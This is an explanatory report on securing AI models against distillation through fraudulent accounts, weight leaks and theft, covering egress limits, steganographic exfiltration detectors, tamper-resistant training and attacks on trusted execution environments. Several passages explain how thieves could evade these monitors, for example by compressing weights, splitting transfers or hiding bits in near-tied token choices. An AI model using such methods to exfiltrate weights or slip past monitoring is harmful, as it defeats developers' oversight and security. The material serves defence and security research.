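In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is a normal way for a company to make a smaller version of its own model, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. It also doesn't sell Claude in China.

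| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the coordination of tools |

Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It said it had high confidence in each identification, but these are still one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic also used them to argue for export controls that would limit those competitors' supply of chips.

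The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could have that many, so a cap on each account would have caught honest customers too. The accounts stood out only when Anthropic looked at them together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. A prompt that looked harmless by itself became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

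The companies bought their access from resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's own service and several cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to detect.

Replacing accounts on that scale takes continuous work. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic takes 20 days on average to find and ban an account. A reseller that wants to keep 20,000 accounts running has to open 1,000 new ones a day. If Anthropic cuts the average to 10 days, the reseller has to open 2,000 a day.

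Bans can therefore make copying more expensive even when the copier replaces every banned account. Suppose, using invented prices, that a false account costs $7 to open and allows 700 exchanges before it is banned, which adds one cent to the cost of each exchange. An identity check that raises the price of an account to $70 would increase the added cost to ten cents. Also banning accounts twice as quickly would increase it to 20 cents, or about $3.4 million for the 16.8 million exchanges that 24,000 accounts would have allowed at the original rate. That would stop a hobbyist or a small criminal group, but a company that wants to compete with Anthropic might well pay it.

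Speed also matters because a ban stops further copying but leaves the competitor with the answers it has already collected, much as a thief keeps copied weights. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If a developer took weeks to investigate each network, a competitor would collect many of the new model's answers before the developer banned anyone.

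Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, which it said gave it an unusual view of the process up to the launch of MiniMax's model. It didn't say when it banned the accounts. A developer sometimes has a reason to wait before banning accounts, because watching a network can reveal more of them, while banning the first few warns the operator. But waiting also lets the operator collect more answers from the model. A short delay may be worth it if the operator is copying the model, but a developer should hardly wait if the accounts are getting help with weapons.

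Acting against people who sell fraudulent accounts can reduce the supply of new ones. Storm-1152, a group based in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals, along with tools for passing identity checks. These were ordinary Microsoft accounts rather than accounts for an AI model. Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure and, by its own figures, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%.

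### Identity checks and their costs

Anthropic responded to the copying by improving its detection of coordinated accounts and sharing technical signs of the activity with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also strengthened verification for the types of account fraudsters had used most often, which were those for education, security research programmes and startups. Its post doesn't describe the new checks, so they could range from confirming a university email address to inspecting a passport.

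Honest applicants in these groups may also find it hard to prove who they are. A student's college may not provide email addresses, and a startup may be two people who haven't registered a company yet. Independent security researchers often work alone, some under pseudonyms, so a strict identity check could turn away the people most likely to report a jailbreak.

Even an accurate check can reject many honest people, because they greatly outnumber the fraudsters. If a check rejects 1% of 1 million honest applicants and 90% of 24,000 fraudulent ones, it stops 21,600 fraudulent accounts but also turns away 10,000 honest people, nearly a third of everyone it rejects. The number of honest applicants and the error rates are invented, and Anthropic published no figures for its own checks. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would reduce the harm, though fraudsters would appeal too.

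Identity checks reduce privacy for everyone who passes them, because linking an identity document to an account turns stored conversations into a record of what a named person asked, perhaps about an illness or a legal problem. The documents would also be worth stealing, and the developer may have an outside supplier check them. The Mythos group reportedly benefited from information stolen from one supplier and from access through another, so developers have reason to worry about how well suppliers protect the data they hold.

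Looking for suspicious patterns avoids collecting documents, but the developer then has to analyse the behaviour of all its customers. If companies share the results, several of them could block somewhom one has wrongly flagged. Developers can avoid some of these problems. On Azure, Microsoft lets its reviewers read conversations only when its monitoring has flagged them and a manager has approved the access. Before suspending an account for confirmed abuse, it normally emails the customer and gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. That email may be the first sign a customer gets that their key has been stolen.

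A developer can also require more proof of identity only where a false identity would do the most damage. Someone who wants help with homework shouldn't need a passport, but it is reasonable to ask for one before letting an account write exploits or use a model like Mythos. Better checks could also help honest users, by letting Anthropic loosen some of Fable 5's cyber filters, and might have spared American users the shutdown of June 2026. A security researcher might accept an intrusive check in exchange for a less restrictive filter, as long as people who decline can still use the ordinary model.

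## When model weights are copied: the LLaMA leak and limits on access to weights

A developer can cancel a stolen API key because every request passes through servers it controls, but it has no such control over copied weights running on someone else's computer. Meta faced this problem in March 2023, when the weights of its LLaMA models leaked.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta had announced LLaMA on 24 February as a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. *Runaway LLaMA*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 test tasks. Meta let researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations request the weights under a noncommercial licence, rather than selling access or releasing them publicly. According to CyberScoop, Meta said it would approve requests case by case.

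About a week later, somebody posted a link to the complete package on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which needs no central server because people who download a file also pass pieces of it to each other. Others soon uploaded the weights to GitHub and Hugging Face, where programmers share code and models. According to Futurism, someone with early access had most likely leaked them. Meta didn't deny the leak, and Boughedda quoted the company as saying that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

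Meta sent takedown requests. In one, quoted by Vice, it called a GitHub user's copy "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", and that copy went offline. The head of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights. Takedown requests work on websites whose owners respond to legal notices, but BitTorrent has no such owner. LLaMA remained easy to download through several torrents, and someone asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own GitHub page.

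A developer that loses control of a hosted model has much better options than one whose weights have been copied. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document of that name, adds details about what is apparently the Claude Mythos Preview breach described earlier. Contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

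Meta could refuse further downloads from its own site, but it couldn't make existing copies stop working. It had no logs of what people asked their copies, so it couldn't look for misuse. It also couldn't force anyone to install a corrected version or keep a safeguard classifier running.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says in a footnote that it may be difficult or impossible for a model to pass the company's misuse tests once its weights are public, because fine-tuning probably removes the safeguards.

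### RAND's security levels

Since a developer can't recall a copy, it has to stop the thief before the copy is complete. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, examines how much protection that would take. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five security levels. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, summarises each level by the attackers it should stop.

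| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

A company's security level depends on its weakest point. Well-protected data centres do little good if an engineer keeps a copy of the weights on a poorly protected laptop. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, mentions that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights.

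Anthropic says an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. A thief who takes over one employee's account would therefore still need the second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. By February 2026, Anthropic also made holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. It rejected sensitive operations from outside approved network locations even when the credentials were valid, so a stolen token alone wouldn't let a thief perform them from his own computer.

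OpenAI has kept its most capable models behind an API to keep control of the weights, as it told VentureBeat around the time of RAND's 2023 interim report.

Anthropic designed its measures to stop criminals, activists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It doesn't claim that they would stop a state that specifically targets the company, or a "sophisticated insider", which it defines as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. That definition includes employees who have the right permissions but no special skill, so Anthropic's target is arguably a little short of SL3.

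Anthropic says that no leading developer can yet withstand the most capable state attackers. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which begins to define what protection against them would require, appeared only in May 2026. Outsiders can't fully check the weaker protections already in place. The blog commentary notes that Anthropic's August report lists ten controls but redacts caveats on six, without identifying which six.

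Anthropic also expects the motive for stealing weights to grow, because identity checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities through false accounts. A developer that closes fraudulent accounts should therefore expect some of the same people to try to steal the weights.

### Limits on outgoing data

One of Anthropic's controls makes use of the fact that weights are very large files. It restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The time a thief needs is

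time = size in bits ÷ bits sent per second.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days, at 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. The table also covers two smaller files and a connection of 1,000 megabits a second.

| File | 1,000 megabits/s | 10 megabits/s | 1 megabit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
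| The same weights compressed to a quarter | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| LLaMA's largest model, at 2 bytes per parameter | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 12 days |

The limit gives the developer time to notice a theft in progress. If copying the weights takes nine days, a security team that notices the transfer on day eight can still block the traffic and leave the thief with an incomplete model, which is of little use, but after day nine the thief has a full copy. The limit therefore has to be low enough that copying takes longer than the company needs to detect and stop it. A company that takes two weeks to investigate unusual traffic would need a much lower limit.

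In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary. It expected them to become low enough "over time" that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected. It said the work had already required it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helps detect other attacks.

The table shows one way around the limit. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, and a thief who rounds the weights to 4 bits before sending them has a quarter as much data to send. The rounded model is usually somewhat worse, but a thief might well accept that. The limit also protects smaller models less. LLaMA's smallest model would take about three hours to send at 10 megabits a second.

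A thief can also split the theft across many servers. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server is allowed to send 10 megabits a second, together they could send a terabyte in 80 seconds, before any human could react. The developer therefore has to limit the total traffic leaving the data centre as well as the traffic from each server.

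Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold several terabytes. Two-person approval makes this harder for a single dishonest employee, but two employees working together could approve each other's requests. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had prototyped doing its main work under extreme security, including isolation from outside networks. It hadn't focused on equally strong physical protection, and it added new goals for securing its data centres. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

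### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A server that answers customers can't be completely isolated, and the developer can't limit its data rate below what those customers need. A limit of 10 megabits a second allows 108 gigabytes a day, but Rinberg and colleagues note that AI providers often move hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres daily.

A thief who controls such a server could hide the weights in the model's answers, using a technique called steganography. When "big" and "large" would work equally well, for example, the server could use one word to stand for 0 and the other for 1. Customers would see ordinary text, but the thief's partner could pose as a customer, collect the answers, and decode them.

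Rinberg and colleagues detect data hidden in a model's answers by repeating the calculation. A model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. The same model with the same request and seed should pick the same token. The developer records every request, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server repeats a random selection of the requests to check the answers. The selection has to be secret, because a thief who knew which answers the developer would check could hide data in the others.

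Honest servers also produce mismatches, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the order of the calculations changes with how busy the server is. This can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal options. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an honest server with that seed would be to produce each token, and flag the very unlikely ones. The thief can then hide data only in differences small enough to look like the effects of rounding.

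They tested the method on open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reduced the information a thief could send unnoticed to less than 0.5% of the amount possible without it. If the model takes up a terabyte and the service sends about a terabyte of answers a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper reports the false positive rate inconsistently, as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in its list of contributions.

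In a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) applied the earlier paper's classification to four models and raised an alarm at the first token classified as dangerous. This rule raised false alarms on at least 98% of honest sequences of 250 answers and missed every sequence from one kind of attacker. The earlier paper hadn't specified when to raise an alarm, so the result counts against this alarm rule more than against the earlier paper's estimates. Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.

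Their own detector adds up weak evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly the detector reacts. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and λ is 2. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8, and a clean one by 0.8. If an honest server produces suspicious answers 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to rise. If half the answers are suspicious, the score passes 200 after about 13 answers.

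The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that score, however long the monitoring continues. Allowing for errors in estimating *q* raises the limit on the chance of a false alarm to 1%. The real detector averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious". This limit holds only while the requests and software resemble those used to estimate *q*, so the developer may have to recalibrate the detector after an update.

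The detector raised an alarm in every simulated sequence when the attacker didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to catch, though he can hide data only where two options are nearly tied. On Qwen3-32B, the detector caught him after a median of 85 answers when he sent 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught him within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest runs of that model produce more large mismatches, which makes his harder to distinguish.

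At 0.03 bits per token, sending a terabyte takes about 260 trillion tokens. If a service generated a trillion tokens a day (an invented figure), the transfer would take roughly nine months, or a little over two if the thief compressed the weights to a quarter of their size. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slow leaks can still reveal small secrets.

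Rinberg and colleagues argue that if stealing a model takes months or years, it may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has it. That is reasonable for a competitor who wants the best model on the market, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out. A slow leak therefore matters more for safety than for business.

The method also assumes that the thief has no other way to send data and that nobody has tampered with the logs or the checking server. An attacker skilled enough to take over the servers that run the model might get at those too. The idea has moved from experiments on small models to a prototype that, by October 2026, Anthropic was running on its live service to check that answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic had also begun signing all its internal token traffic to detect changes along the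 way, and had found one rare, harmless fault.

### Making released weights resist misuse

If a copy leaks anyway, or the developer publishes the weights on purpose, any remaining protection has to be built into the weights. The developer could also encrypt the weights so that they run only inside protected chips, but this works only as long as the decryption key in the chips stays secret.

Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards hard to remove by fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues simulated an attacker during training. They repeatedly fine-tuned the model on harmful material, measured how much of the blocked ability came back, and adjusted the original weights so the same attack would recover less of it. Another part of the training kept the model useful for ordinary tasks. They reported that the safeguards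 survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) then showed that small changes to the fine-tuning procedure could defeat the protection. The method prepares a model for the attacks its designers simulate, but real attackers can keep trying other settings. They also work on their own computers, so failed attempts use some computing time but don't risk a ban or alert the developer.

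*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, describes a different approach, in which the model never learns the dangerous material. The researchers used a list of terms to find training documents that might relate to biological threats, then ran a classifier on those documents. They removed the ones it flagged and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data.

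The filtered models did badly on test questions about biological threats but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted learning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The researchers found filtering more than ten times as durable as earlier methods applied after training. It makes sense that teaching a model new knowledge is harder than undoing training that suppresses knowledge it already has.

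However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the request or through a search tool, so someone who has the right documents can get help understanding them. The results also come from small models, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking, because much of the dangerous biological knowledge is in specialised papers that most users will never need. A model that can find and fix faults in code has already learned most of what it needs to attack that code, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so filtering can't fix a model that someone has already stolen.

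### The case for publishing weights

Many developers publish their weights on purpose, as Meta did with the Llama models that followed the leak. In a working draft on AI and security on his site Educated Guesswork, ekr (2026) argues that anyone who uses a hosted model must trust the provider with their data and trust it to give appropriate answers. Running a model locally is somewhat safer, but a model trained by an untrustworthy company may behave maliciously. He concludes that people need both hosted and open-weight models from developers they can trust.

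Open weights also protect users from the decisions of a single company or government. If Fable 5's customers had been running a downloaded model in June 2026, nobody could have taken it away, tightened its filters overnight or kept their conversations for 30 days.

The benefit to safety research is easier to demonstrate, because much research on defences depends on models that anyone can download. Peng and colleagues relied on such models, as did Zhang and colleagues, and both studies of hidden weights needed models that the researchers could run and alter themselves. Outsiders could have done very little of this work through an API.

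However, a developer can't withdraw weights after publishing them, whereas one that waits can still publish later, once it knows more about what people do with them. That is a good reason to publish weaker models freely and wait with the strongest ones. The argument for waiting is weaker if equally capable weights are already public. The blogger who reviewed Anthropic's August report thinks they are, and names GLM 5.3 as a match for Mythos 5, though he offers no test results to support this.

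As a compromise, Meta chose who could have LLaMA's weights, but it gave each of those people a complete copy. It could instead have let researchers study and alter the model on its own servers, where it could end anyone's access at any time. That would have made a leak less likely, but it would also have let Meta watch the research and stop projects whose findings it disliked.

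## Keeping weights secret in hardware: the TEE.fail attack and key revocation

A developer could distribute an encrypted copy of a model's weights that only certain protected chips can decrypt, instead of distributing readable weights as Meta did with LLaMA. The machine's owner could then run the model without seeing its weights.

A developer might put weights on machines it doesn't own for several reasons. Large models already run on other companies' clouds, and a developer short of computing power may have to rent more. A hospital may need the model in its own building because privacy rules stop it from sending patient records to an outside company. A military customer may keep its computers off the internet, so the model would have to run on them. Encrypted weights on protected chips could in principle keep these customers' data hidden from the developer and the developer's weights hidden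 from the customers.

The protected part of such a chip is a trusted execution environment (TEE), meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the memory that a protected program uses and blocks other software, including the operating system, from reading it. Intel's SGX protects individual programs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others. Nvidia's Confidential Computing offers similar protection for its graphics chips, which do most of a language model's calculations.

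### Releasing the key to a chip

Before the developer hands over the decryption key, it needs evidence that the key will end up inside a genuine TEE. The evidence is an attestation, a signed statement by a chip about which hardware and software it is running. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes how attestation works on current chips. A developer could use it to release a key as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, keeps the decryption key on a server of its own (the key server) and sends the encrypted file to the customer.
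2. The customer's machine starts the developer's software inside a TEE. The chip calculates a fingerprint of that software, called a measurement, which changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The software creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a matching private key that never leaves the TEE.
4. The chip puts the measurement, its firmware version and the public key into a report, and signs the report with its attestation key. The chip's manufacturer has certified that key.
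5. The key server checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, makes sure that nobody has revoked the certificate, and compares the measurement and firmware version with those the developer has approved.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the TEE's public key and sends it. The software in the TEE recovers the decryption key, decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

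If the customer alters the software to save the decrypted weights to disk, the measurement changes and the key server does not send the key.

The scheme works only while nobody outside the TEE can read its memory and nobody learns the attestation key. The memory holds the private key, then the decryption key, and finally the weights. Anyone who has the attestation key can sign a false report about any software on any machine.

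The attestation key is a particular weakness because the key server, in this simple form, accepts any genuine chip. A thief can buy his own server, extract its attestation key and sign a false report that he is running the approved software, all without touching the customer's machine. If he also has a copy of the encrypted weights, the key server will send him the key to decrypt them. The weights are therefore at risk if the key server accepts even one type of chip whose attestation key can be extracted.

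The developer also has to trust the manufacturer. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows either the attestation key or the secret the chip derives it from. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an employee of the blockchain company Ritual argues that a government could force Intel or AMD to disclose such keys, but calls this speculative.

### The attacks of autumn 2025

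In September 2025, two groups published attacks on TEEs in servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the machine. KU Leuven said its researchers spent less than 50 euros building the interposer for their attack, Battering RAM. According to Intel, the attack let them read and change memory that SGX was protecting. SecurityWeek reported that it also broke AMD's SEV-SNP.

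Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the second attack, WireTap. It extracted an SGX machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The equipment cost under $1,000. The researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain system whose computers share a secret, and the network sent them the secret. A key server that releases model weights would rely on attestations in much the same way.

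*TEE.fail*, by some of the same researchers, followed on 28 October. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe the first attack of this kind on server-grade DDR5 memory, the type in current machines. They also bought their equipment second-hand for under $1,000, whereas earlier research had estimated about $170,000 for a comparable set-up. They say hobbyists could build theirs.

In the TEE.fail attack, researchers extracted a key from a fully updated Intel server with Intel's highest trust rating. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign SGX or TDX reports without a TEE. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected products as its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6.

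On AMD's Zen 5 server chips, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine. They bypassed a feature that AMD had added to stop earlier software-based attacks. They didn't forge attestations on AMD, but the result matters for model weights because the key that decrypts the weights would be in the same kind of protected memory. An attacker might also be able to take the weights directly. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data.

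Chuang and colleagues got around Nvidia's protection indirectly. They took an attestation from a graphics chip in another computer and presented it as their own, so a chat interface for a language model passed Nvidia's check while running without any TEE protection. They didn't report extracting a key from the Nvidia chip. Their false Intel report was apparently enough, because the software they attacked relied on that report to establish which machine the graphics chip belonged to.

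The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The owner of a machine has both, but a remote hacker lacks physical access. A news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time needed at three minutes, while the Ritual employee puts it at about 15. The two figures may cover different parts of the work, and either would be short enough for a technician with a plausible reason to open the machine.

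The attack works because these chips encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time. Someone watching the encrypted traffic can therefore recognise when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out what it is. SGX on personal computers varied the encryption with every write. Intel gave up that protection on servers to increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Large language models need the extra space, since even the smallest version of LLaMA takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

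Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs don't promise to stop physical attacks like these. Both had said before the attack that their server TEEs don't fully protect against someone with physical access. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption with an update to the chip's built-in code, and AMD planned no firmware update for TEE.fail. Yet many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine. If a developer sent encrypted weights to a customer's building, the customer would have the physical access that Intel and AMD say their TEEs don't fully protect against.

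### New attacks in 2026

Some attacks published in 2026 don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April. A malicious cloud company could use it to read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP and to forge their attestations. It worked every time. The researchers had told AMD about the attack in August 2025, and AMD issued firmware updates.

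A developer can recover from a flaw like Fabricked because an update fixes it. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes the formal process for Intel's own chips. Intel issues new signed components, the machines' operators install them, and attestation then shows which machines have them, so a key server can refuse the rest. This works only if the update removes the weakness and the attacker hasn't already taken something that still works after the update.

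*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the seed behind the key that signs attestations. AMD's attestation keys change when the firmware does, which normally lets a key server reject a key that belongs to a vulnerable version. Someone with the seed could presumably calculate the keys for newer firmware and make a machine running old, vulnerable firmware look updated. The seed is built into the chip, so nobody can replace it as they would a stolen API key.

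Attackers can also exploit the connection between the two computers. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that secures ordinary web traffic. An attacker can divert a connection so that one side checks a genuine TEE but sends its encrypted data to a compromised machine. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affects products in use, including the system Meta built to process WhatsApp messages privately. A key server that relied on the same protocol could check a genuine TEE but send the key to a compromised machine.

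The most recent physical attack, from September, is *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an interposer that drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The encryption on these servers keeps data confidential, but the chip cannot check that the data is current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers forged attestations and switched a protected virtual machine into debug mode. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited.

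DDRop needs software control of the server and brief physical access. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the interposer costs under $200 and that no simple software patch is possible. Unlike earlier DDR5 equipment, the interposer is compact and runs at the memory's normal speed, which makes it harder to notice. Intel and AMD again classed the attack as out of scope.

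Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. A future chip could vary its encryption and check that memory is current, but servers already in use would stay vulnerable until replaced.

### Checking where the chip is

Since the physical attacks can't be patched, the main defence is to keep attackers away from the machine. Large cloud companies do this with armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. But an ordinary attestation report contains no evidence of where the server is, so a report from a guarded data centre looks the same as one from the attacker's basement.

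In several schemes, the organisation that runs a data centre signs a statement containing the unique identity of each chip it owns. The key server first checks the usual attestation, then looks for a signed statement about the same chip. The manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to one chip, so a key extracted from a chip that no statement covers fails the second check, even though its signature is genuine.

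| Scheme | Who can vouch for a machine | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | Cloud companies registered with AMD | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data centre's operator | Machines with an additional security module, real or virtual |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm |

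In July, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) published a draft format for Intel's statements, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. The third scheme comes from a group that includes the researchers who wrote Flashbots' *Mind The Gap*. The main advantage of TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own proposal, is that it works across manufacturers. He also stresses its speed. In his tests, it added about 5 milliseconds to an attestation, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for producing a report with the extra security module. Speed should matter little here, because a machine needs the decryption key only when it loads the model.

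Cloud providers have adopted proof of location unevenly. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Microsoft's Azure proves that a protected machine is in its cloud, but customers can't independently check the Microsoft software underneath. Google Cloud had no signed proof of location for TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machines, though it was reportedly working on one.

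For weights on a large cloud, proof of location protects against a thief who extracts a key from a server at home, but not against the cloud company's own staff. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines. An insider would need only minutes, but would have to bring equipment past the guards and open a running server without anyone asking why.

The hospital and the military customer are harder cases because they keep the machines in their own buildings. A signed statement would only confirm that the people the developer wanted to keep out have the chip. The developer could seal the machine, inspect it and make theft a breach of contract. These measures might be enough for a hospital with a reputation to protect, but they wouldn't stop a government that wanted the weights.

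### Revoking an extracted key

If somebody notices that an attestation key has leaked, the manufacturer can revoke the key's certificate, and key servers will stop accepting it. Sakurai warns that this can take time, because someone must report the compromise to the manufacturer before it can update its revocation list. An organisation that signs statements about its own machines can withdraw a statement immediately. A developer that runs its own key server can also act immediately, by blocking the chip's identity.

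Noticing the leak is harder, since a forged report looks exactly like a real one. A careful developer would log the chip identity behind every key request and look for an identity that appears in two places, or for a request made when the real machine had no reason to restart. But the thief needs only one successful request, because once he has the decryption key and the encrypted file, he never has to contact the key server again. Revoking his attestation key a minute later would stop him from getting the key to the next model, but he could still decrypt this one.

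The key server therefore has to do most of its checks before it releases a key. Chuang and colleagues suggest that it accept only chips on a list of those approved and kept in physically secure places. A thief would then have to extract a key from one of those chips. A developer could also have a person approve every new machine. This is practical because a data centre adds machines far less often than users ask questions, and a delay of a few hours would do little harm.

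An approved chip may have been compromised before the customer bought it. Elod raised this problem on Intel's discussion forum after TEE.fail, in a post titled *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*. Someone could extract a key from a second-hand processor and use it months or years later, so locking the server in a secure room wouldn't help. Elod asked Intel for its official recovery steps and how long they take, but the post had no replies as of November 2025.

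The Ritual employee describes a factory reset of SGX as a partial answer. The reset gives an Intel machine a new identity, and statements about the old one become invalid, so a report forged under the old identity would fail when checked against current statements. An operator could reset every machine once it is inside the secure building, as Sakurai also suggests. The reset doesn't repair the memory encryption, though, so anyone with later access to the machine could extract the new key too.

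The developer should also encrypt each version of the model with a different key, so that a leaked key can't decrypt the next version. None of this affects weights that a thief has already decrypted, which, like the leaked copies of LLaMA, can't be recalled.

### Revocation planned in advance: Blu-ray discs

The film industry faced a similar problem with Blu-ray. Every player needs secret keys to decrypt films, and its owner can take it apart at leisure. The designers of AACS, the copy protection on the discs, assumed that people would extract some of those keys and built in a way to revoke them.

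A disc player may never connect to the internet, so revoking a key can't depend on sending the player a notice. Lotspiech, one of the inventors of the method AACS uses, calls such devices stateless receivers. They can't record past messages and can use only what was stored in them at the factory and what is on the disc in the drive. Revocation therefore has to work through the disc, which carries the encrypted film and encrypted copies of the film's key. The publisher prepares those copies so that revoked players can't decrypt any of them.

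A simple method would be to give every player its own key and put one copy of the film's key on the disc for each player still allowed. With 2³⁰ players (about a billion) and 16-byte keys, the copies would take up about 17 gigabytes. Giving all players the same key would take only 16 bytes, but the publisher couldn't exclude one player without excluding all of them.

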